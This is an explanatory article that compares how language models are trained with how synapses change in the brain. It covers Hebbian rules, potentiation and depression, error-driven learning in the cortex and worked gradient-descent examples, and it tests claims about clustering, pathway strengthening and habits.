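# Neural network training and biological learning compared: clustered representations, repetition and habits in language models

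## What the comparison claims, and the basic terms

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its core is an artificial neural network, a large set of simple calculating elements joined by connections of adjustable strength. The name and some of the early ideas came from the study of the brain. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) begins the history in 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described nerve cells as on-off logic devices. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that connections between nerve cells grow stronger when the cells are active together. Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 perceptron was a machine that adjusted its connections according to whether its predictions were right.

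Hebb's idea is still the popular explanation of how such networks learn. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Press release* (2024), which announced the Nobel Prize in Physics for John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton, likens the connections in a network to synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. Its example of training is "developing stronger connections between nodes with simultaneously high values". A caption in Science News Explores' *Two AI trailblazers win the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics* gives students a shorter version, saying that the more the nodes or neurons "talk", the stronger their links. Technically's *AI and neuroscience* (2026) extends the resemblance to whole pathways in the brain. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) uses the word "habit" for the growing tendency of the company's models to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors.

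Descriptions like these run together three claims, which researchers can test separately:

1. Training makes representations cluster. A representation is the list of numbers by which a model encodes an input at one stage of its calculation. The claim is that inputs of the same kind end up with similar lists.
2. Repeated signals strengthen pathways, as use strengthens synapses. A pathway is a chain of connections that carries one relation between input and output, such as the one from a country's name to its capital.
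3. Enough repetition leaves something like a habit, roughly an action that persists after its result has lost its value.

Evidence for one of these claims is easily mistaken for evidence for another. In *How Far Can You Go with Hebbian Learning*, the psychologist James McClelland describes a small network that learns by a version of Hebb's rule, without an error signal. Each of its competing units comes to respond to its own cluster of similar inputs. Networks that learn from errors can also group their inputs, and they can completely change which inputs count as similar. A cluster inside a trained model therefore doesn't show which kind of rule produced it, and the clustering claim could be true even if the strengthening claim is false.

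A comparison between two systems is useful when the same cause produces the same effect in both, because then a person who knows how one responds to a change can predict how the other will respond. A similar appearance is not enough. McClelland gives a case where the predictions differ. A purely Hebbian rule strengthens a response because it occurred, even if a different response would have been better, whereas an error-driven rule weakens the wrong response. Someone who watched only the successes would see improvement with practice under both rules.

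*Lost in Translation*, a 2024 paper on language models and the brain, distinguishes an "implementational level", at which brains use spiking cells and electrochemical signals while language models run on silicon with floating-point arithmetic. Two systems can differ entirely at that level and still respond alike to repetition, delay or a withdrawn reward, so experiments are needed to find out whether brains and language models do.

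### Neurons, units and a sentence about tea

A neuron is a nerve cell. When it fires, a burst of electricity runs down its long fibre, and the fibre's end usually releases molecules that excite or inhibit the next cells. These connections between cells are called synapses, and lasting change in their strength is called synaptic plasticity. Quanta Magazine puts the human brain at 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, while BrainFacts puts it at 1,000 trillion synapses, so the synapse count is evidently a rough estimate.

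The counterpart of the neuron in an artificial network is the unit. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight of the connection that carried it, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function, such as one that turns negative totals into zero. The result is the unit's activation. Suppose that two activations, 0.5 and 2.0, arrive over connections with weights 0.8 and −0.3. The total is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so the unit's activation is zero. If the second weight were −0.1, the total and the activation would both be 0.2. A weight is therefore an adjustable number that sets how strongly one unit's output affects another. It corresponds to the strength of a synapse, but a unit is much simpler than a neuron. According to Quanta Magazine, a modern network needs five to eight layers of units to match the complexity of one biological neuron.

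A layer is a set of units at the same stage of the calculation, and their activations make up that layer's representation of the input. Most current language models are transformers, networks in which each layer also has an attention step that brings in information from earlier in the text.

Given the unfinished sentence "She stirred her tea with a", a language model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model's layers transform these lists, one layer after another. The model then gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, such as 0.60 to "spoon", 0.05 to "stick" and 0.01 to "pencil" (the figures are invented). A separate step picks a token according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the calculation starts again.

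During training the correct continuation is known. The loss measures how badly the model predicted it, and for a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −ln p(next token)

The loss is −ln 0.60, or about 0.51, if the text continues with "spoon", and about 4.61 if it continues with "pencil". Gradient descent then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. After one such step on the "spoon" version, the probability of "spoon" might rise to 0.62 and the loss fall to 0.48.

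Pretraining, the first and longest stage, repeats this over a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on chosen examples. A company that wanted elaborate prose, for instance, could supply a few thousand sentences in which people stir their tea with silver teaspoons. In reinforcement learning, the model generates several endings, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, so no correct ending has to be supplied. All three stages change the model's weights.

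### Change in the weights and change in the context

Adding the sentence "Every spoon was in the wash, so she took what lay on her desk" before the first one raises the probability of "pencil", perhaps above that of "spoon", without changing any weights. The attention steps carry information from the new sentence to the end of the text, so the same weights produce different activations. The text a model is processing is its context, which includes the user's message, the earlier conversation and any instructions the operator has placed before them. Researchers call a model's adaptation to its context in-context learning. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that it follows from ordinary pretraining. A model trained to predict many kinds of text lowers its loss by using the earlier tokens to identify which kind it is processing.

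In-context learning can look like a change in the weights, and in one respect the mathematics of the two coincides. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, compare the output of an attention step with the context, A(C,x), and without it, A(x), where x is the token being processed. The next part of the layer multiplies this output by a matrix of weights, W. They ask what change to W would make up for leaving the context out, and the smallest such change is

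ΔW = W(A(C,x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

Multiplying ΔW by A(x) gives exactly the missing difference, W(A(C,x) − A(x)), so the altered matrix without the context produces the same result as the original matrix with it. The researchers stress that the computer never performs this update, so nothing remains in the weights when the conversation ends. Each token would also need its own ΔW, because the formula contains x. The equivalence does not prove that the network learns in any ordinary sense, since it holds for any prompt and even for a network with random weights.

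A model's weights normally stay fixed after its release. Praise in a chat does not change them, as the news outlet Transformer explains in *Teaching AI to learn*. The "memory" that some assistants have of their users is stored text, which the system looks up and adds to the context. *Teaching AI to learn* also says that updating weights in training "directly mirrors how biological neurons adjust their connections". Even if that were right about training, it would not apply to use. A released model can complete the tea sentence a million times and, given the same context, will still assign "spoon" the same probability as it did the first time. In a brain, by contrast, two cells firing together can itself trigger a change in the synapse between them. The claim that use strengthens a pathway is therefore false for a model with fixed weights and can apply at most to training.

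Even when a company retrains a model on what its customers do, the training run changes the weights, and the use only supplies data for it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, retrains its coding model this way. The company collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' reactions into rewards, computes new weights, tests the result and releases it, all in about five hours. The direction of the change depends on the reward, so frequent use of a behaviour that earns bad scores can lead training to weaken it.

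Researchers are also building models whose weights do change after release. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) tests "fast weights", which update while the model reads. A frozen model answers questions with the whole document in its context, then with only the last part. A third version answers from the last part alone, after its fast weights have updated over the whole document. Any improvement of the third version over the second must come from the updated weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) takes a model whose weights have been rounded to save space and shifts them only within the range that rounds to the same stored values. On a set of questions about obscure facts, the altered model answered 78–88% of those that the released model could not. Both systems need an explicit procedure that rewrites weights. *Nested Learning* (2025) treats the division between training and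 use as a design decision. It argues that what a model picks up from its context fails to last because nothing in the usual design transfers it to the more permanent levels.

OpenAI's goblins show why it matters whether a change is in the weights or the context. OpenAI traced the rise in ChatGPT's mentions of the creatures to a reward in reinforcement learning that favoured creature words. The obvious cause had seemed to be an instruction in the context, which produced the "Nerdy" personality that users could select. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". However, when the company tracked the mentions over the course of training, they had risen by nearly the same proportion without the instruction as with it, which points to the weights.

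OpenAI used both kinds of repair. It removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. OpenAI therefore added an instruction against mentioning goblins for GPT-5.5 in Codex, the company's programming tool. The instruction didn't change the model's weights, and OpenAI published a command to remove it for users who preferred the goblin mentions.

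Context may also influence a model's behaviour less than it seems to. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that models can encode new meanings defined in a prompt and still fail to use them in simple tasks. This also matters for the clustering claim, because a model may have an orderly representation that its behaviour doesn't depend on.

### Training as evolution

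Some writers think training is more like the evolution of a species than an individual's learning. In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman compares training to evolution and in-context learning to what an individual learns. He points out that pretraining takes several orders of magnitude more text than a person ever encounters, and that adding a skill by fine-tuning takes a large dataset, whereas people can pick one up from an explanation or a few examples, much as a model can from its prompt. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning* that animals learn fast because they are born with highly structured brains, and that most of their behaviour comes from the genome. A network usually starts from random weights, which is why *Rethinking supervised learning* (2020) likens its training more to a simulation of evolution than to an adult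 learning a new concept.

Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) tested this analogy in *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers*. Water fleas grow a protective helmet when they detect the chemical traces of a predator, and genetically identical fleas do not grow one when the traces are absent. Evolutionary theory predicts such flexibility where conditions vary and the cues are reliable, and fixed traits where conditions are stable. The researchers trained small four-layer transformers to fit curves and label handwritten characters, and varied how often the right answers changed and how reliable the examples in the prompt were. Then they gave the models prompts that contradicted what they had learned in training. Stable tasks mostly produced models that answered from their weights, and changeable tasks with reliable prompts produced models that followed the context, as the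 theory predicts.

However, when prompts were perfectly reliable, the character-labelling models kept using the context even when the labels never changed. In biology, the disadvantages of staying flexible should have eliminated this behaviour. Staying flexible may have almost no disadvantage for a transformer, or the fixed solution may be too hard to learn.

The comparison with evolution also has trouble accounting for what training stores in a model. In a discussion summarised by thezvi in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel objects that evolution has to fit everything into about 3 gigabytes of DNA and so passes on a way of acquiring knowledge, while pretraining puts the knowledge itself into the weights. Buckman also concedes that language models have more parameters than human DNA can match, and that a model at the start of a conversation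 is far more capable than a newborn. Karpathy, an AI researcher, distrusts both biological comparisons because language models are trained to imitate text that people have put on the internet. Willison quotes him as saying that the result is closer to "ghosts or spirits" than to animals.

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) compares model training to learning within a single lifetime. It matches pretraining to the slow learning of the cortex, the context to working memory and the hippocampus (a brain structure that stores new episodes quickly), and fine-tuning to the consolidation of memories during sleep. The comparison to sleep is weak because a released model has no equivalent of sleep, and its contexts reach the weights only if someone turns them into training data.

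The meaning of the habit claim depends on which of these mappings is used. If pretraining corresponds to a person's practice, a stock phrase that a model produces whether or not it is useful may be a habit. If pretraining corresponds to evolution, the phrase is more like an instinct, and experiments on how people and animals acquire habits would be the wrong basis for predictions about it.

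## What strengthens and weakens a synapse

Activity often strengthens a synapse, but it can also weaken it or leave it unchanged, and the amount of activity poorly predicts which will happen. The claim that training strengthens a network's pathways as use strengthens synapses therefore accounts for only one of the effects that use can have.

In *The Organization of Behavior* (1949), Hebb proposed that if the fibre of a nerve cell A is close enough to another cell, B, to excite it, and A "repeatedly or persistently takes part in firing" B, some growth or chemical change makes A more effective at firing B. His statement was narrower than the popular version, "cells that fire together wire together". McClelland calls the source of that phrase unknown, while *Non-Hebbian spike-timing-dependent plasticity in cerebellar circuits* credits it to the neurobiologist Carla Shatz.

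The slogan leaves out the requirement that A help to fire B. If a flash of light makes two cells fire at the same instant, each through its own input from the eye, neither has helped to fire the other, so Hebb's sentence gives no reason for a synapse between them to strengthen. His sentence also allows A's connection to B to grow while B's connection to A does not. It describes only growth, and theorists added weakening later.

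### Potentiation, depression and timing

The experimental evidence began with Bliss and Lømo (1973), *Long-lasting potentiation of synaptic transmission in the dentate area*. They stimulated a bundle of fibres leading into the hippocampus in anaesthetised rabbits, with either 10 to 20 pulses a second for 10 to 15 seconds or 100 pulses a second for three to four seconds. In 15 of 18 rabbits, single test pulses then produced a stronger response than before, for 30 minutes to 10 hours. Neuroscientists call this lasting increase long-term potentiation.

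The voltage change that the synapses produced in the receiving cells grew in 43% of the experiments, and the cells' combined spike, which showed that they had fired, came sooner in 57%. Bliss and Lømo concluded that the synapses had become more efficient and that the receiving cells had also become easier to excite. A more excitable cell responds more strongly to all its inputs, so stronger synapses were only part of the explanation, even in the founding experiment.

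At many synapses, potentiation depends on a protein called the NMDA receptor. The sending cell releases glutamate, which binds to receptors on the receiving cell. One kind, the AMPA receptor, opens at once and raises the receiving cell's voltage a little. The NMDA receptor also binds glutamate, but at the cell's resting voltage a magnesium ion blocks its channel. The magnesium leaves only when the voltage rises much further, typically because the cell has fired and the spike has travelled back into its dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs. Calcium then flows in through the open channel and starts reactions that can add AMPA receptors to the synapse, so the next release of glutamate has a larger effect. *Presynaptic Ionotropic Receptors Controlling and Modulating the Rules for Spike Timing-Dependent Plasticity* describes the NMDA receptor as a coincidence detector, because its channel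 opens only when there are signals from both the sending and the receiving cell. This explains why, as McClelland reports, an input too weak to cause potentiation alone can do so if a strong input arrives on other fibres. The strong input raises the voltage enough to unblock the channel.

A smaller amount of calcium weakens the synapse, according to O'Reilly (2026) in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*. Theorists predicted this weakening, called long-term depression, as a counterweight to potentiation before experimenters produced it with low-frequency stimulation, according to *Modeling somatic and dendritic spike mediated plasticity*. In these experiments, continued use weakens the synapse. McClelland describes another kind of depression, in which a neuron fires and the synapses from its silent inputs weaken.

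Timing can also reverse the result. Bi and Poo (1998), in *Synaptic Modifications in Cultured Hippocampal Neurons*, repeatedly paired spikes in connected rat neurons. If the receiving cell fired within 20 milliseconds after the input arrived, the synapse strengthened. If it fired within 20 milliseconds before the input, the synapse weakened. Shifting the timing by less than 5 milliseconds was enough to go from the most weakening to the most strengthening, and gaps of more than about 50 milliseconds produced practically no change. The slogan can't account for this, because two cells that fire 10 milliseconds apart fire together whichever goes first. Hebb's sentence fits better, because an input that arrives after the receiving cell has fired cannot have helped it fire.

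How much spike timing matters in a living brain is less certain. McClelland points out that spike timing there tends to vary a good deal. O'Reilly objects that the original protocol used isolated pairs of spikes, with about a second between pairs, and that with denser, more realistic activity the result depends on the level of activity rather than on timing.

### Why Hebbian growth runs away

The simplest Hebbian rule changes a synapse's strength w by

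Δw = η x y

where x is the activity of the sending cell, y is the activity of the receiving cell and η is a small positive number that sets the speed of learning. The trouble is that y itself depends on w. With a single input, y = wx, and the rule becomes Δw = η x² w, so the stronger the synapse, the faster it grows. If x is 1 and η is 0.1, every occurrence adds 10%. A synapse that starts at 0.5 reaches 1.3 after ten occurrences, 59 after fifty and nearly 6,900 after a hundred. Koplow, Poggio and Ziyin (2026), in *Ubiquity of Emergent Hebbian Dynamics in Regularized Learning*, show that the same thing happens with a whole matrix of weights, whose overall size can only increase under the rule.

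Real synapses have a maximum size, but that alone would not solve the problem. If all active synapses reached the maximum, they would lose the differences that store what the animal has learned.

Oja's rule, from 1982, subtracts a term that grows with the receiving cell's activity:

Δw = η y (x − y w)

In the example above, the change is now +0.0375 when w is 0.5, zero when w is 1 and −0.6 when w is 2, so the synapse settles at 1. When a cell has many inputs, the combined strength of their synapses is limited in the same way, so the synapses compete. Those whose inputs tend to be active together strengthen while the others weaken, until the cell responds most to the pattern along which its inputs vary most. McClelland prefers a similar rule, Δw = η y (x − w), which moves each synapse's strength towards the activity of its input whenever the receiving cell is active. If the input is silent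 at that moment, x is 0 and the synapse weakens, as in the experiments on silent inputs.

The BCM rule, named after Elie Bienenstock, Leon Cooper and Paul Munro, uses a threshold, θ, on the receiving cell's activity:

Δw = η x y (y − θ)

Active synapses strengthen when the cell's response y is above the threshold θ and weaken when it is below. The threshold moves, for example with the recent average of y². If θ and the input x are both 1, a response of 2 strengthens the synapse by 2η, while a response of 0.5 weakens it by 0.25η. But if the cell keeps responding at 2, θ rises towards 4, and the same response then weakens the synapse by 4η. A long period of heavy use therefore makes further strengthening harder. McClelland notes that the model predicted depression after repeated weak trains, and that it makes cells more selective, because inputs that excite a cell only weakly become weaker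 still.

Synaptic scaling is slower and affects all of a cell's excitatory synapses together. In cultured cortical neurons, these synapses grow stronger when a drug silences the cells for two days and weaker when a drug makes the cells overactive. Scaling multiplies the synapses' strengths by roughly the same factor, so strengths of 2, 1 and 0.5 might become 1.6, 0.8 and 0.4. The cell's total input then falls, but the relative strengths of its synapses stay the same, which preserves what the cell has learned.

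Because of these brakes, learning can weaken a cell's synapses on average. This happens in the simulated hippocampal cells of *Parallel Computational Subunits in Dentate Granule Cells Generate Multiple Place Fields*, and it makes the cells' few large responses easier to detect.

### What coincidence leaves out

A mouse that finds food at the end of a path has to learn from choices it made seconds earlier. The spikes behind those choices are long over when the reward arrives, so a rule with a window of 20 milliseconds can't connect the two. Three-factor rules deal with the delay by splitting the change into two steps. Activity at the synapse first leaves a temporary chemical mark, the eligibility trace, without altering the synapse's strength. A third signal, such as the release of dopamine, then converts whatever remains of the trace into a lasting change:

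Δw = η M e

Here e is the trace and M is the third signal. Suppose, for illustration, that the trace halves every second. Dopamine that arrives after two seconds then produces a quarter of the full change. If no dopamine arrives, the synapse doesn't change, however often the two cells fired together. O'Reilly cites evidence for such traces in the basal ganglia, structures beneath the cortex that help to select actions, and more recent evidence for them in the cortex.

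Dopamine carries information about the outcome but very little about what each synapse contributed. In the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, the neuroscientist Mark Harnett says the drawback is that all the neurons and synapses "basically get only one signal". The eligibility trace limits the change to recently active synapses, but some of those may have worked against the successful action.

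The hippocampus can also learn without repetition. Some of its neurons, called place cells, fire when an animal is in a particular spot, the cell's place field. A single plateau potential, a long-lasting rise in voltage in the cell's outer dendrites, can create a place field by strengthening inputs that were active seconds before or after it. A mouse running at 25 centimetres a second covers half a metre in two seconds, so the strengthened inputs can include some that were active well before the mouse reached the spot where the plateau occurred. Neuroscientists call this behavioural-timescale plasticity. The cell need not have fired when those inputs were active, and the time window is about a hundred times as long as the one that Bi and Poo measured.

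Another plateau can move an existing field by strengthening some inputs and weakening others. O'Reilly describes this learning as fast and generally transient, and suggests that it works alongside slower changes elsewhere. It complicates the comparison with language models, because one event can produce the change and the number of repetitions therefore predicts almost nothing about it.

Even within one neuron, the rule for strengthening synapses can differ from branch to branch. Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025), in *Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*, tracked synapses on two sets of dendrites in one type of mouse cortical neuron, the basal dendrites near the cell body and the apical dendrites, which reach towards the brain's surface. Basal synapses tended to strengthen if they were active when the cell fired, much as Hebb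 proposed. Apical synapses strengthened if they were active along with their neighbours on the dendrite. Blocking the cell's spikes reduced strengthening at the basal synapses but not at the apical ones. Hebb's rule requires an input to help fire the cell, so it can't explain which apical synapses strengthen.

An earlier experiment also found a difference between compartments. In *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022) taught mice to fear a sound. Afterwards, the sound evoked larger responses in the tuft (the outermost apical branches) but not in the basal dendrites, and the cells fired more. They measured the responses of dendrites, not individual synapses, so their result supports the division between compartments but doesn't identify the rules.

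### Whether the cortex computes errors

Suppose a mouse reaches for a drop of water and misses. Thousands of neurons contributed to the movement, and a better attempt might require some of their synapses to strengthen and others to weaken. Working out which synapses should change, and in which direction, is called the credit assignment problem. Artificial networks solve it with backpropagation, which starts from the error at the output and works backwards, layer by layer, to calculate how a change in each weight would affect that error.

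*Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning* reports that fibres from another part of the brain carry graded error signals to the cerebellum, which adjusts movements. Whether the cortex also learns from error signals is disputed. O'Reilly argues that it must approximate backpropagation, because no other known procedure has been shown to produce abilities close to a human's through learning. He sees no reason to expect that Hebbian rules, which pick up which inputs tend to occur together, could train a network with many layers.

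This argument from engineering is incomplete because evolution may have found a method that engineers have not, although O'Reilly thinks this increasingly unlikely given how many people have searched for one. If Zador is right that the genome supplies much of the brain's structure, the brain also has less to learn than a network that starts from random weights. McClelland agrees that Hebbian learning is the weaker method but thinks people may underestimate it. For instance, giving a Hebbian network the correct category label as an extra input changes how it groups the other inputs, without any error signal.

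O'Reilly also proposes a mechanism. In his theory, cortical activity represents a prediction for about a tenth of a second and then what actually happened for another tenth. No neuron has to carry the error as a separate message, because the error is the change in activity between the two periods. Each synapse follows the rule

Δw = x⁺y⁺ − x⁻y⁻

where the minus signs mark activity during the prediction and the plus signs activity during the outcome. He suggests that the thalamus, a relay station beneath the cortex, produces the alternation. Some of its cells receive many ordinary inputs from higher cortical areas, which would carry the prediction, and a few very strong ones from lower areas, which fire in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds and would carry the outcome.

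Jang, Flores and colleagues, including O'Reilly, tested the rule in slices of mouse hippocampus in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* (2026). They stimulated the input fibres for two consecutive periods of 100 milliseconds, each at 25 or 50 pulses a second, while injecting a matching low or high current into the receiving cell. They repeated each pattern ten times. In the table, 1 means low activity and 2 means high activity in the sending and receiving cells. The last column gives the synapse's strength half an hour later, relative to its starting strength.

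| Activity in the two halves | Plain Hebbian rule (sum of the products) | O'Reilly's rule (difference of the products) | Measured strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, then high | 5 | +3 | 1.42 |
| High, then low | 5 | −3 | 0.73 |
| Low throughout | 2 | 0 | 1.12 |
| High throughout | 8 | 0 | 1.09 |

The synapses with the most activity did not change significantly, and two patterns with equal amounts of activity had opposite effects. This is strong evidence against the general rule that synapses strengthen with use, but weaker evidence for backpropagation in the cortex, because the slices came from the hippocampus, each pattern was tested on only 11 to 18 cells, and the receiving cells often fired less than the researchers intended. More importantly, the experimenters imposed the rise in activity. A synapse that responds to such a rise could take part in error-driven learning only if the rise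 reflects an error in a living brain.

Recordings from living mice bear more directly on that question. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained six mice to rotate a striped pattern on a screen using only the activity of eight to ten cortical neurons. Activity in half of these neurons turned the pattern towards the rewarded angle, and activity in the other half turned it away. Because the researchers had assigned these roles, they knew which way each neuron's activity ought to change, which is normally impossible to know. The mice improved, mainly because the neurons that turned the pattern the wrong way became less active.

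For each burst of activity, the researchers checked whether the signal in the outer dendrite was larger or smaller than the activity near the cell body would predict. While the pattern was turning towards the target, the dendritic signals were relatively large in the helpful neurons and relatively small in the unhelpful ones, and the reverse was true while it was turning away. All six mice showed this difference. A signal broadcast equally to every neuron, as dopamine roughly is, would have moved both groups in the same direction. When the researchers used light to activate inhibitory cells that act on the outer dendrites, the difference between the groups disappeared and the mice failed to learn properly.

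The McGovern Institute, where the team works, quotes Harnett as calling this the first biological evidence of neuron-specific teaching signals in the cortex. The signals were faint, though. The dendritic measurements identified rewarded trials with 63% accuracy and predicted success before the outcome with 57% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The signals followed the change in the error, whereas standard backpropagation uses the error itself. The inhibitory cells also made the neurons less active in general, which might itself have impaired learning. Francioni and colleagues leave open how much the signals change synapses and how much they are part of the brain's ongoing computation.

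Another recording strengthens that last doubt. Scheib, Newman and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sensorimotor encoding in tuft dendrites and somata*, trained mice to lick one of two spouts according to a sound, then moved both spouts to the right, so that the old movement towards the right spout often hit the left one. These errors rose from 6% to 42% of the trials that called for the right spout. The mice corrected only some of the errors, so the researchers could separate activity due to the error from activity due to the correction. The distinctive signal in the tuft dendrites accompanied the correction. Francioni and colleagues used a different task and studied a different cortical area, so the results do not conflict, but dendritic activity after a mistake may be part of correcting the movement and unrelated to assigning credit.

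Koplow and colleagues write that there is still no strong evidence that the brain can run any form of gradient descent. But they don't take Hebbian changes as proof that it doesn't, because networks trained by gradient descent can produce changes that look Hebbian. Measuring how synapses respond to paired activity is therefore unlikely to settle whether the brain uses gradient descent. A more decisive experiment would be to follow individual synapses in a learning animal and test whether the signal in a dendrite predicts which of its synapses will strengthen and which will weaken.

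## What changes a weight, and how far this resembles Hebbian learning

Neuroscientists have to infer the brain's learning rules from experiments, but programmers chose the short formula that trains a language model. This rule changes a weight in proportion to the activity at its input times the error at its output. The Hebbian rule uses the activity at the output instead of the error. The two rules change a weight in the same direction when the active output is correct, and in opposite directions when it is wrong.

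### From a prediction to a change in a weight

The last layer of a language model gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The score of token i is

zᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ

where xⱼ is the activation of unit j in the layer before and wᵢⱼ is the weight from that unit to the token. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

The exponential makes every number positive, and dividing by the total makes them add up to 1. If token c is the one that actually came next, the loss, −ln p_c, becomes

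loss = −z_c + ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

Gradient descent needs to know how the loss responds to a small change in each score. The term −z_c responds only to the correct token's score, at a rate of −1. The logarithm responds to every score, and its rate for token i turns out to be exactly pᵢ. Together they give

∂loss/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − tᵢ

where the target tᵢ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for all the others. With three tokens whose scores are all zero, each probability is 1/3 and the rate for the correct token is −2/3. Raising its score by 0.01 does lower the loss by about 0.0067.

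A change in the weight wᵢⱼ changes the score xⱼ times as much, so the rate for the weight is (pᵢ − tᵢ)xⱼ. Gradient descent moves the weight the other way, by a step whose size depends on η:

Δwᵢⱼ = η (tᵢ − pᵢ) xⱼ

Rong (2014), in *word2vec Parameter Learning Explained*, works through this derivation for an early program that learned vectors for words. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (2026) arrives at the same error term for the output scores of a current language model. In words, the two rules are:

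- Gradient descent: change = η × (error at the output) × (activity at the input)
- Hebbian rule: change = η × (activity at the output) × (activity at the input)

Under both gradient descent and Hebbian learning, a weight from a silent unit doesn't change. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) points out that one unit's gradient for one example is its list of inputs multiplied by a single number. A Hebbian change has the same form, so the rules differ only in that number. Under gradient descent, it can be negative even when every activity is positive.

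Multiplying out the bracket shows how much of Hebb's rule gradient descent contains:

Δwᵢⱼ = η tᵢ xⱼ − η pᵢ xⱼ

The part with tᵢ is Hebbian because it strengthens the connections from the active inputs to the token that occurred. The part with pᵢ subtracts what the model had already predicted. *Context Staircase* (2026) splits the updates in the same way for embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter a model. O'Reilly's proposed rule for the cortex also subtracts a prediction from an outcome. The Hebbian slogan "fire together, wire together" omits this subtraction, which explains why learning stops.

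### Three repeats and one mistake

A simple example is a model with three possible tokens, "spoon", "stick" and "pencil", and a single input whose activity is always 1. The step size is 1, which is far larger than in real training but makes the arithmetic easy to follow. All the weights start at zero, so all the scores do too, and the next token in the training text is repeatedly "spoon".

| Repeat | Probability of "spoon" before the update | Change in the weight to "spoon" | Change in each of the other weights |
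|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | +0.67 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 0.58 | +0.42 | −0.21 |
| 3 | 0.72 | +0.28 | −0.14 |
| 4 | 0.80 | +0.20 | −0.10 |
| 11 | 0.93 | +0.07 | −0.03 |

The eleventh repeat changes the weight by a tenth as much as the first, even though the text is the same. Rong makes the same observation about word vectors, whose weights hardly change if the predicted probability is very close to the target.

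The effect of a Hebbian rule here depends on what counts as an output's activity. If training forces the "spoon" output to 1 and the others to 0, each repeat adds the same amount, 1, to the weight. If the outputs keep the model's own probabilities, all three weights grow by 0.33 at the first repeat. The scores stay equal, so the probabilities stay at one third however often the model reads the sentence.

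Now suppose a trained model gives "spoon" a probability of 0.90 and the other two tokens 0.05 each, and the text continues with "pencil". The weight to "spoon" changes by (0 − 0.90) × 1 = −0.90. The connection weakens even though the input and the "spoon" output were both strongly active. A Hebbian rule using the same activities would strengthen it by 0.90.

The weight to "pencil" grows by 0.95, and the probability of "pencil" rises to 0.24, while the probability of "spoon" falls to 0.67. The weight to "stick" falls by 0.05, but the probability of "stick" rises from 0.05 to 0.09 because the weight to "spoon" falls much more. A weight can therefore weaken while the behaviour it supports becomes more likely, so a researcher who tracked only that weight would draw the wrong conclusion.

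*Diversity or Precision?* (2025) describes next-token training as rewarding the correct token and giving all other tokens a reward of zero. The other tokens' probabilities still fall as the correct token's rises, because all the probabilities must add up to 1. Training on one continuation therefore makes the alternatives less likely, even if they never appear as errors in the data.

In real text, the same beginning also continues in different ways. If 60% of the sentences with a given beginning continue with "spoon" and the model gives it a probability of 0.60, the weight rises by 0.40 in 60% of cases and falls by 0.60 in the other 40%. Both products are 0.24, so on average the weight doesn't change. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, states the general result that under plain gradient descent, a token's score stops drifting when its average predicted probability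 matches its frequency in the data. The final weight therefore depends on the proportions of the continuations, and adding more sentences in the same proportions affects only how quickly the model reaches it.

### Credit from later layers

A unit in the middle of a network has no correct answer to compare its activation with. Backpropagation calculates an error for it from the errors at the output and the weights that lead there:

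error of unit j = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ (tᵢ − pᵢ)

*From Projection to Prediction* (2025) gives this expression, with the opposite sign, for the signal that passes from a language model's output back to its last hidden layer. When the model wrongly predicted "spoon", the output errors were −0.90 for "spoon", +0.95 for "pencil" and −0.05 for "stick". Suppose that two hidden units are equally active, and that unit A's only output connection is to "spoon" and unit B's is to "pencil", each with a weight of 1. Unit A's error is then −0.90 and unit B's is +0.95. If a small change in either unit's input changes its output by an equal amount, the weights from active inputs into A will fall and those into B will rise.

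A Hebbian rule would treat A and B alike, because it uses only the activity on the two sides of each connection. A and B differ in where their outputs lead. The same activity in the same unit can even produce opposite changes at different times, if training has altered the later weights in between. So how often a connection is used cannot predict whether training will raise or lower its weight, let alone whether a pathway across several layers will grow.

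### What Adam and weight decay change

Programmers rarely train language models with plain gradient descent. A common choice is Adam, an optimiser (a procedure that turns gradients into changes of the weights) that rescales the step for each weight separately. Leaving out small corrections, its update is

Δw = −η m / √v

where m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares. If one weight has a steady gradient of 1 and another a steady gradient of 0.001, gradient descent moves the first a thousand times as far, while Adam moves both by about η. The sign of the error still decides the direction, but its size counts for much less.

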